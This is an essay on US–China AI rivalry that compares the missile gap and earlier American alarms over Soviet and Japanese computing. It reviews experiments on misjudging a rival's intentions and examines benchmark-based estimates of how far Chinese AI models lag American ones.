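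The Soviet biological weapons program is a very strong precedent for people who distrust Chinese promises on AI. The Soviets exploited American restraint in a dual-use technology, under a treaty that had no inspections. However, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. If he was telling the truth, the Soviets did not believe that the United States had given up biological weapons, even though it had.

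### Is there an AI gap?

Belfield and Ruhl liken warnings of an "AI gap" with China to the missile gap. They point to US and allied strength in chips, influential research and skilled people. They also cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who thinks a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to chase abilities that may be out of reach, much as Khrushchev misled Americans about missiles. They do not recommend complacency, and they want more intelligence work on rivals' capabilities. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has also applied the missile gap analogy to AI.

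The title of Christopher Mouton's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (RAND, 2023) comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which Americans facing nuclear war worry that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to hide in. Mouton lists an AI gap among current worries, along with gaps in hypersonic missiles and cobalt. He asks governments to work out which gaps matter for national security before they respond to all of them, though he doesn't claim that the AI gap is imaginary.

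Satellites could count Soviet missiles because an ICBM site of 1961 needed railway lines and large buildings. The September estimate was accurate because analysts knew what to look for. Satellites reveal less about AI. They can find a data centre and help analysts estimate its computing power, but they cannot show how good a laboratory's algorithms are or which models it has kept back. In that respect AI is closer to Biopreparat, whose institutes looked like ordinary research centres from outside. But AI is easier to judge in one way, because anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, whereas no American in the late 1950s had seen a Soviet ICBM up close.

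Thirteen months passed between the first Corona satellite photographs and the estimate that ended the belief in a missile gap. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time, so even an estimate based on good evidence could describe a balance that no longer existed.

The missile gap was also a fear of falling behind, whereas Americans who worry about Chinese AI often say the United States has a small lead. But in the contest model, a government overspends if it merely mistakes a distant rival for an equal, so Americans could repeat the mistake of the 1950s without claiming that China is ahead.

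The missile gap is famous because it was such a large mistake, which makes it a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* says senior officials tend to judge all estimates by the two or three that made an impression on them, although many others can never be checked. Hardly anyone remembers the estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles that held up in 1961. A fair test would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which came true, and it would include closer comparisons with AI, such as American alarms over Soviet and Japanese computing. Without such a list, a writer can cite Biopreparat to argue that governments should worry more, with as much historical support as one who cites the missile gap to argue that they should worry less.

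## Earlier American alarms over Soviet and Japanese computing

Americans have twice before feared that a foreign country would overtake them in computing. In the early 1960s some officials thought the Soviet Union would use computers to run its whole economy and outproduce the West. Twenty years later many people in Congress thought Japan was about to take the lead in artificial intelligence. Neither happened. These cases are closer to the argument about China than the missile gap is, because they also concerned computing.

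### Soviet cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched cybernetics in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Soviet press first denounced it as a pseudo-science, but Soviet scientists made it respectable after Stalin's death. In 1961 they published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and the Communist Party included cybernetics in its new programme. The most ambitious scientists wanted a national network of computer centres that would gather economic data and help planners steer the entire economy.

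The historian Slava Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics. John J. Ford, who headed a CIA task force on the subject, believed that Moscow meant to use it to win the Cold War. On 15 October 1962 he was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at Robert McNamara's house when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to the president. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that by 1970 self-teaching computers might control whole Soviet industries, and concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

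Schlesinger raised the matter with President Kennedy in November, and Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have a panel of experts compare Soviet and American work. One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, had already written that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American companies were doing for themselves. He also doubted that computers would improve economic policy much. If Arrow was right, Ford had overestimated both the Soviets and the value of computers to economic policy. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who worked with the panel, recalled that it dismissed the CIA's report as a "fairy story".

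The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination, but the CIA went on issuing warnings. In 1964 its analysts reported that the Soviets had chosen a site in Moscow for the headquarters of an automated economic information system, and that architects were already designing the building. The institute responsible for the system had a few crowded rooms and no computer until 1967, when it received a slow, unreliable machine that it had to install in a local high school. Its first network linked that machine to one other, in Leningrad. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see Soviet progress for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. In 1966 the CIA counted 350 Soviet computer centres that might become nodes in a national network, although few such centres had more than one computer.

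Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames fighting between institutions for the Soviet failure to build a civilian computer network. He rejects the explanation that Soviet engineers were simply too backward, because the armed forces had networks that worked. When economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share its network, the ministry replied that it got all the money it wanted while they got none, and that if the two cooperated neither would get any. Officials whose power depended on the old planning system also delayed reform until the effort failed. Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* contrasts this with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which had steady government money and researchers who worked together.

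The CIA's main error was therefore in its reading of Soviet politics. Its analysts mistook a campaign by Soviet enthusiasts for government policy. The enthusiasts were asking for money and authority that they never received. Jervis described this habit of seeing a single plan behind the actions of people who disagree with one another.

### Whether the scare paid for American computing

Simon joked that his panel had been too honest. He thought that if it had called the Soviet programme dangerous, American AI researchers would have had all the money they could use for years.

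From 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts its budget at $2.3 million a year, about a third of it for AI. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research there, remembered having more money than he could spend.

The evidence that the scare produced this money is circumstantial. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, was close to Wiesner and to two members of the cybernetics panel, and he split his time between ARPA and Wiesner's staff. Gerovitch thinks the scare drew science administrators' attention to how people and computers work together, but he cites no document in which an official approved ARPA's computing budget because of Soviet cybernetics. ARPA created the office in 1962, before the panel met, and Licklider had set out his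 main ideas in an article two years earlier. He told the Pentagon that commanders needed computers they could interact with directly, an argument that didn't depend on what the Soviets were doing.

The scare may have cost some American researchers funding. Heinz von Foerster, a leading cybernetician, recalled that officials wanted to get rid of the field, and Gerovitch thinks its new association with communism was one reason.

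### Japan's Fifth Generation

The link between alarm and money is much better documented for Japan. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. These would use many processors at once and draw conclusions from stored knowledge through logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Robert Cooper, then DARPA's director, thought Japan mainly wanted automatic translation, because it was at a constant disadvantage in dealing with countries that did not use its language.

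Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) write in *Japan's technology policy* that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that the government was funding basic research to benefit the whole world. They were answering critics who complained that the project had produced nothing to sell, so they had a reason to describe its original aims modestly.

Americans had good reason to be nervous, because Japanese companies had overtaken them in memory chips within a decade and had hurt the American car and television industries. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in their book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to dominate AI too. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American programme that followed, Roland (2002) records that computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little" but that Congress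 took him seriously. Feigenbaum had long received DARPA money, and he told Congress that DARPA should be part of the response. He stood to benefit from the alarm, but he had also been to Japan and seems to have believed what he wrote.

Cooper did not believe it. He and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, also visited Japan and came home convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Kahn wanted a big programme anyway, because he thought chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. His first proposal, in September 1982, cited competition with Japan. The May 1983 version named the Soviet Union as the threat instead, but kept the same three main fields of research.

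Japan was a more effective argument in Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper said later, and he claimed to have gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. When he asked for $50 million to start the programme, a senior congressional aide told him that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and ought to spend much more. Historians seldom find such a plain admission of threat inflation. The episode also shows the limits of better intelligence, since Cooper had judged Japan correctly and used the false picture anyway.

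Kahn wrote in 1982 that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI, but the available figures show no such advantage. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over 11 years, which is $38 million a year. According to the National Research Council, US federal spending on AI research in 1984 was $57 million, excluding DARPA's new programme. The comparison is rough, because the two sums do not cover exactly the same kind of work and private companies in both countries also did their own research.

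### What the two countries got for their money

President Ronald Reagan signed the law funding the Strategic Computing Initiative in December 1983. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), presented the initiative as an answer to military problems, though its subtitle, "New-Generation Computing Technology", echoed the Japanese project's name. Over ten years DARPA spent just over $1 billion, about 2.4 times the cost of the Japanese project. It failed to produce the machines with broad, general intelligence it had hoped for, but Roland's assessment shows that the program's individual parts did better than the program as a whole.

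| Part of the programme | Result |
|---|---|
| Self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon University kept developing its own research vehicles |
| Computer assistant for Air Force pilots | Some useful components, then cancellation |
| Battle planning for the Navy | Two working systems for planning and analysis |
| Speech recognition and language processing | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
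| Computer vision | Fell well short |
| General-purpose expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) | Fell well short, though specialised ones worked |
| Computers with many processors | Worked, but were very hard to program |

Speech recognition shows how the money could do lasting good. DARPA and the government's standards bureau tested competing systems every year on the same tasks, so each laboratory could see which methods worked and adopt them. Dragon Systems, a small company that won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, released a program in 1997 that transcribed continuous speech with a 23,000-word vocabulary. DARPA also funded DART, a logistics program that the armed forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland repeats a claim that DART alone repaid everything the initiative had spent on AI, but gives no calculation.

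American companies also organised a response. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, where they agreed to form the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Researchers from competing firms would work together, and the companies that paid for a project would have exclusive use of its patents for three years. Congress reduced the antitrust risk for such ventures in 1984. Members invested $300 million in MCC over eight years. In its best-known AI project, Cyc, researchers tried to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form computers could use. Cyc outlived the consortium but did not lead to general machine intelligence either.

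Japan built the machines it had planned. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors, and describes the system as the fastest in the world for processing knowledge. Hardly anything from the project reached the market. Watkins, drawing on a 1992 *New York Times* report, credits it with training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

By Roland's account, the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. He gives part of the credit to Strategic Computing, and the rest to chip makers, software companies and even the film and games business. Feigenbaum's warning could therefore be counted a success, because it prompted the spending that kept the United States ahead. But if Cooper and Kahn were right about Japan's technical choices, Japan's project would have disappointed whatever Americans did.

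The broader worry about Japan was better founded than the worry about its AI. Japanese firms were winning the market for memory chips, and the US government and American manufacturers set up another consortium, Sematech, to slow them down. The mistake was to assume, based on a plan that had barely begun, that Japan would repeat its manufacturing success in AI.

### What these cases can say about China

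Japan was an American ally, which limits the comparison. Some officials worried that American weapons might come to depend on Japanese chips, but nobody expected Japan to attack, and American spending on AI did not make Japan less safe. The alarm was economic, so it is weak evidence of how a security dilemma develops. The Soviet Union was an enemy, but the cybernetics scare did not become a spiral either, because neither government built much in response to the other's plans.

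Both episodes are more directly relevant to interpreting published ambitions, such as China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. The CIA could have learned more from the Soviet institute's budget and lack of a computer than from what its supporters wrote. By the same test, a foreign programme with money, equipment and the backing of powerful ministries deserves much more attention than Soviet cybernetics did.

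Even a false alarm can lead governments to fund useful research. A paper from the early years of Strategic Computing, put online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), suggested that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster and more intelligent computers. Britain, France and West Germany had started research projects too. An American who thought the Chinese threat exaggerated could still welcome the research funded in response to it.

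But alarm also affects how the money is spent. Congress wanted products, so Cooper insisted on vehicles and cockpit assistants with target dates, although Kahn thought nobody could predict the results of such research. The National Research Council found that the programme shifted federal AI funding towards applied work. When the programme did not meet its grand promises, DARPA quietly dropped its name and turned to other work, and Congress never demanded a full account of the billion dollars.

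The argument that such alarms are justified because they lead to useful research is weaker for superintelligence than it was for speech recognition. Getting a dictation program a few years early put nobody in danger, but much of the case against racing today is that haste could lead to a catastrophe.

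## Experiments and surveys on judging a rival's intentions

Experimenters can test on a small scale how beliefs about a rival affect decisions. They put randomly chosen people in the same crisis, change how some of them think about the rival, and compare the choices. Nobody can do this with the missile gap to see whether the United States would have built fewer missiles if one belief had been different. The crises in the experiments involve warships or small sums of money rather than AI, so they test the habits of judgement that Jervis described but don't show how much those habits drive the AI rivalry.

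### Taking the other side's perspective

People who worry about spirals often recommend empathy, because they expect a government that sees itself as its rival does to understand the rival's fear. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, tested this with parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. Abbe (2026) describes the design in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph. In 2016, respondents considered two confrontations, in the South China Sea and around Hawaii. The researchers asked some of them to consider the other side's perspective first.

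Respondents in both countries attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. These accounts contradict each other, so at least one public misjudged its own country's motives or its rival's, though the experiment can't show which public was wrong. Chinese respondents were also far more suspicious of American intentions than Americans were of Chinese intentions.

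Perspective-taking then made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory move with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate in response, because they saw the move as a sign of weakness.

The likely reason is that people cannot observe a rival's thoughts and have to infer them from what they already believe. Suppose a rival withdraws some ships. Someone who thinks the rival is mostly frightened will imagine a nervous government offering a truce, and will want to accept it. Someone who thinks the rival wants to dominate will imagine an ambitious government losing its nerve, and will want to press on. Both have done the exercise properly. If the Chinese respondents were right about American aims, their reaction was also the sensible one.

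American opinion of China has hardened since 2016. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. Abbe suspects that Americans might now react more as the Chinese respondents did, but she reports no repeat of the experiment in her review.

Smaller experiments suggest the same dependence on context. Students in Zhejiang province who took a partner's perspective sent the partner more money when the rules rewarded cooperation and less when the rules made them competitors. But in a simulated arms race among Canadians, pairs in which both players tended to take the other's perspective reached peaceful outcomes more often, while pairs who felt more sympathy for each other reached them less often. Both players were Canadian, so they probably had little reason to think their "enemy" was really malign.

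Reminding people of reassuring facts doesn't seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable Is the Security Dilemma?*, surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that theorists expect to calm a security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade, nuclear deterrence, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. This suggests that talking people out of a spiral may be hard, but a sentence in a questionnaire is a weak treatment. A government that could tell a rival's defensive systems from its offensive ones would have much better evidence than a reminder that the two can differ.

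Abbe concludes that imagining the other side's view is not enough, and that officials must also seek information about its motives and intentions. A government can also volunteer its own view. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned the Chinese general Li Zuocheng. By Milley's account, people in the Chinese government feared an imminent American attack, and he called to tell them that none was coming. Abbe thinks the call may have helped avert a crisis.

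### Mirror imaging in the laboratory

Psychologists have observed something like mirror imaging, the error that Team B saw in the CIA, in a simple task. A "director" who can see only some of the objects in a grid tells a participant which ones to move. To follow the instructions correctly, the participant has to ignore the objects hidden from the director. In one comparison that Abbe reviews, 65% of American students moved a wrong object or had to ask what the director meant. Only one Chinese student did either, and only once.

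Abbe infers from such experiments that Americans may be at some disadvantage in reading Chinese rivals. The evidence for a national difference is weaker than that result suggests. A similar experiment found the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults, and a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 mental tasks found very few differences. Abbe herself warns that journals prefer to publish differences, and that the Chinese participants are better educated than most of their compatriots. A task involving a grid of objects is also very different from judging another government's plans for AI.

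People project their own thoughts mainly onto people they regard as similar. In one experiment, German participants assumed that someone with a German name shared more of their knowledge than someone with a Turkish name did. When the other person seems foreign, people are more likely to rely on a stereotype. In another experiment, Americans said they wanted less military activity in the South China Sea, but they generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer China to escalate alone. Those who felt more similar to Chinese people were more likely to think that Chinese citizens also wanted less military activity. This pattern resembles the "perceptual dilemma" that Plous described in the Cold War, in which each side wants restraint and thinks the other doesn't.

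Projection can even correct a mistake. American and British students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were, whereas American adults judged Chinese values more accurately after researchers prompted them to think about similarities. An analyst who follows Team B's warning about mirror imaging could therefore make the opposite error and see China as more alien than it is. These findings do not show that Chinese leaders share American aims, and researchers cannot check the Politburo's intentions with a questionnaire, as they could the students' values.

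The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used a similar phrase for a different idea. After visiting the Soviet Union, he wrote in 1961 that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar" to the American picture of them. Abbe sees the same symmetry today in how Washington and Beijing each call the other expansionist and exploitative. But matching accusations are poor evidence that both are false, since two states that really were ambitious would describe each other in much the same way.

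### Attacking out of fear

*War or Peace* (2017) reports an experiment, the Preemptive Strike Game, that tested whether fear alone could make people attack someone they had no wish to harm. Two players sat at separate computers, and each had 30 seconds to decide whether to click a red button. In the American version, both received $14 if neither clicked. If one clicked, that player received $12 and the other received nothing and could not retaliate.

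Mutual restraint is the best result for both players, as in an assurance game, but it requires a lot of trust. A player who cared only about money and was sure of clicking first should hold back only if the chance of an attack was below one in seven.

The researchers analysed the choices of 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Each student faced one opponent from each country and knew nothing about these opponents except their nationality.

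- **Chinese students** attacked Americans 12 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and Japanese 20 points more often. They expected 46% of Americans to attack them, compared with 34% of Chinese.
- **Japanese students** attacked Chinese 25 points more often than other Japanese, and Americans 11 points more often.
- **American students** attacked all three nationalities at almost the same rate, and expected about half of each group to attack them.

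The researchers then offered the attackers a blue button, which would protect them just as well but leave both players with $12. More than half of the attackers in each country switched to it. Most had apparently wanted safety rather than the other player's loss, which is how a security seeker behaves in the spiral model. A non-negligible minority kept the red button, and 24% of all the Japanese students did so against Chinese opponents.

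The American students were undergraduates from one university, about 19 years old on average, and the researchers wondered whether they were unusually liberal or anxious not to seem prejudiced. A second experiment, with 127 American adults recruited online, supports that suspicion. These participants attacked Chinese opponents 8 points more often than Japanese ones. Before playing, each watched a real CNN interview of two or three minutes that presented economic ties with China as either good or bad for the United States. Those who saw the negative interview were angrier about China's rise and attacked Chinese opponents more.

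The evidence that the interview changed whom people attacked was marginal (p = 0.067, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Participants also played right after watching it, so the effect may not have lasted. The result is still some reason to think that talk of a hostile rival can lead people to act pre-emptively when they would otherwise have held back.

The game is much harsher than most dealings between states. It allows no inspection or negotiation, and whoever moves second loses everything. It closely resembles the AI rivalry only if the first state to reach superintelligence could disarm the rest. If leads last for months and rivals can catch up, a government has time to watch and respond, and the students' fear is a poor guide to how much fear is warranted.

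### Whether reassurance gets through

Unlike the students, the participants in Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) had a way to reassure each other. The experiment tested Andrew Kydd's theory that security seekers can always identify themselves by costly signals, however little they trust each other at first.

The game has two rounds, and players know whether they themselves are benign or hostile but not which their opponent is. If both players defect, each scores 0, and a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1. A benign player scores 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting against a cooperator. For a hostile player, these two scores are reversed. In a single round, a benign player should cooperate only if there is at least a 50% chance that the opponent is benign too.

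A preliminary round with smaller stakes can overcome much deeper distrust. Suppose each player puts that chance at only 20%. Suppose also that other benign players cooperate in the first round, other hostile players defect, and benign players trust in the second round only those who cooperated in the first. These are a player's average scores over both rounds:

| First-round stakes, as a share of the second | Benign player, cooperating first | Benign player, defecting first | Hostile player, cooperating first | Hostile player, defecting first |
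|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

When the first round is worth very little, a hostile player gains by faking cooperation and cheating later, so cooperation is no evidence of benign intentions. When the first round is worth as much as the second, even a benign player won't risk cooperating. When it is worth half as much, benign players do better to cooperate and hostile players do better to defect, so each can tell whether the other is benign or hostile. Kydd proved that a middle range of stakes with this effect exists at any level of trust, although the range moves towards smaller stakes as trust falls.

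As Kydd predicted, benign players found each other most easily when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But players cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts. Even the best signals left them quite unsure about their opponents, and many benign pairs competed. Low initial trust also did much more damage than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes think Mearsheimer's pessimistic school may therefore describe how people behave, even though its logic fails for perfectly rational states.

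The experiments didn't let participants talk, whereas governments can talk, inspect and repeat the exchange many times, so the shortfall in cooperation might be smaller between states. It might equally be larger, because states risk far more than the few dollars at stake for a player in a laboratory. The table suggests that AI gestures that require very little sacrifice will reveal little about a rival's intentions. The channel for serious incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 may well be useful in a crisis, but even an expansionist state would have had little reason to refuse it.

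### Judging a rival in a group

Presidents and party leaders rarely assess a rival alone, but their advisers may not correct one another's mistakes. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which individuals and small groups judged an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. The groups' first estimates were significantly higher than the individuals', and the groups changed their estimates less when new information arrived, including costly signals.

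This evidence doesn't show whether the groups or the individuals judged real adversaries more accurately. Thinking a rival is very resolute is also different from thinking it is very hostile, and can make a government more careful about starting a fight. It is less helpful in an arms race, because a committee that starts by assuming China will never slow down has little reason to slow down itself and might dismiss a real Chinese pause as a trick.

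*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022) reports three earlier group experiments on several errors that tend to make people more belligerent. One is reactive devaluation, or valuing a proposal less because a rival made it. Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone to these errors as individuals, whether or not the group had a leader, and that diverse groups were about as prone to them as uniform ones.

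Haste may also affect how people respond to a rival. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War documents and a study of Ronald Reagan. They found that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while slower thought favours diplomacy. They don't regard the intuition as foolish, because it probably helped people survive in the past. But a government that believes it has only months to act will presumably rely more on intuition.

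### What Americans tell pollsters

Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in 2025 about AI weapons. When the question mentioned no rival, 39% supported American development of them, and support rose to 53% if another country was building them. The 14-point difference roughly measures how many people's support depends on what a rival does, which is the kind of preference found in an assurance game. The condition apparently made no difference to most respondents. Because Gallup asked people to suppose that another country was building the weapons, the poll cannot show how many Americans think China is doing so, or whether they are right.

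The share of Americans who view China favourably rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, according to Pew figures that Abbe cites, though 71% still viewed it unfavourably in 2026. Chinese AI improved greatly over that period, so the public's dislike of China evidently doesn't rise automatically with Chinese capability.

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) stress how far American views on competing with China diverge. They dispute the conventional wisdom, often repeated by politicians, that a consensus on China has existed for about a decade. If Lin and Ralston are right, the phrase "the American perception" of China is misleading, and a Chinese analyst who attributed one settled view to the whole country would be making the mistake Jervis saw in Samoa.

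### From answers to decisions

Ordinary citizens do not set AI policy, but the leaders who do may resemble them more than critics of psychological research often claim. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which researchers had given the same treatment to political elites and to the public. He found that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two. In seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, Kertzer and colleagues found that the elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If elites misread their fellow citizens, they may well misread a foreign government too.

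Average survey answers don't translate directly into policy, because officials see secret intelligence, answer to institutions and bargain with one another. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024) covers 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues found that conflictual decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the debate, even after allowing for the president's own views. Who takes part in the debate can therefore matter more than what the typical expert believes. Small samples also make survey results less precise. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security professionals in 2026, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

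The problem is worse for China, where most of the available evidence comes from students and the general public. The government also shapes what that public thinks. In *Managing Nationalism* (2024), Quek and Chan tested the arguments that Chinese officials use to restrain anti-foreign feeling. These arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though the effect was weaker among the most patriotic. Hostile answers in a Chinese survey may therefore reflect official messages more than they constrain the leadership.

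Pressure from abroad may limit that freedom. In a 2015 survey experiment, Quek and Johnston found that Chinese leaders could make a territorial concession more acceptable by citing the harm conflict would do to development or by accepting UN mediation. Approval fell below the baseline only when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. An American policy meant to force restraint on Beijing could therefore make it harder for Chinese leaders to justify restraint at home, even if they wanted it.

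The Carnegie Endowment (2015) published one of the few analyses of survey data from elites and the public in both the United States and China. It predates China's national AI plan by two years, so it cannot show whether Chinese officials think they are in an AI race with the United States, or what they think Americans would do if China slowed down.

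## American estimates of Chinese AI compared with measurements

American officials and company heads have been estimating China's position in AI since at least 2017. By about 2023 there were enough test results to check some of these estimates, whereas nobody can check estimates of Chinese intentions this way. But the results vary by test. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, measurements of its lag behind the best American models ranged from two to eight months.

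### Turning test scores into months

Most measurements start from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compares the scores directly. Its 2025 edition found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a test of general knowledge fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On a coding test, the lead fell from 31.6 points to 3.7. Some of the narrowing came from the tests themselves, because a test can no longer separate the two countries' best models once they get nearly everything right.

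Analysts therefore often convert scores into time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and 52 days behind when customers could first use it on 23 October. The model had not changed between these dates, so part of any lag depends on the date chosen for the measurement.

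This kind of lag is also backward-looking. A government may care more about how long its rival will take to match today's best model, which requires a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated both gaps for Kimi K3 and found that the forward-looking one was considerably longer.

The choice of tests matters even more, as the V4 Pro figures show. DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied a lag of about two months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) found a lag of 2.2 months on Artificial Analysis's index, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found eight months. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, close to the American models. But it scored 44% on a private test of moving software between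 programming languages, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

The estimate accounts for task difficulty, so analysts can compare models even if they attempted different tasks. On CAISI's published scale, every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

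Private tests generally show a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Companies can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, which is a good reason to give CAISI's result more weight than DeepSeek's, although CAISI's choice of five fields still reflects a judgment about what matters.

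The gap also varies by field. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But cybersecurity isn't always where China looks weakest. In CAISI's (2026) assessment, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model from the previous December in overall ability and one from February in cybersecurity.

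Most of these figures are for open-weight models, which stand in for China because the best ones are now Chinese. A Chinese company may have a better model that it keeps closed, in which case China's true lag is shorter.

### Chips, money and users

A lag of three months is hard to reconcile with the difference in computing power. One estimate puts China's AI compute at about one-seventh of America's. Epoch AI's 2025 catalogue of AI supercomputers implied about one-fifth, and Abiri used one-tenth. A precise count is difficult because some chips are smuggled and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad.

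If American capacity doubled every year, a country with one-seventh of it would be where the United States was nearly three years earlier. China could therefore be three months behind in models and almost three years behind in hardware, and an official who quoted only one of these figures would give a misleading picture.

Part of the explanation is how companies use their chips. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, points out that Chinese laboratories have had fewer customers to serve and could put more of their compute into training. Companies don't publish how they divide their compute, but if a Chinese laboratory hypothetically spent 60% on training and an American one spent 20%, a sevenfold disadvantage overall would shrink to a little over twofold in training. The disadvantage in training grows again when Chinese laboratories need more of their compute to serve customers.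 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

The United States also has a wide lead in spending. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But spending measures effort rather than results, and a dollar buys more in China because wages and prices are lower.

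Chinese models have overtaken American ones on one measure of adoption, total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but American companies earn far more from their models. Downloads vary widely among Chinese models. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had.

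Chan also says that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency and adoption than about reaching AGI. If so, comparing the best models may not measure China's progress toward its main goals.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI, which he called an eternity in his field.

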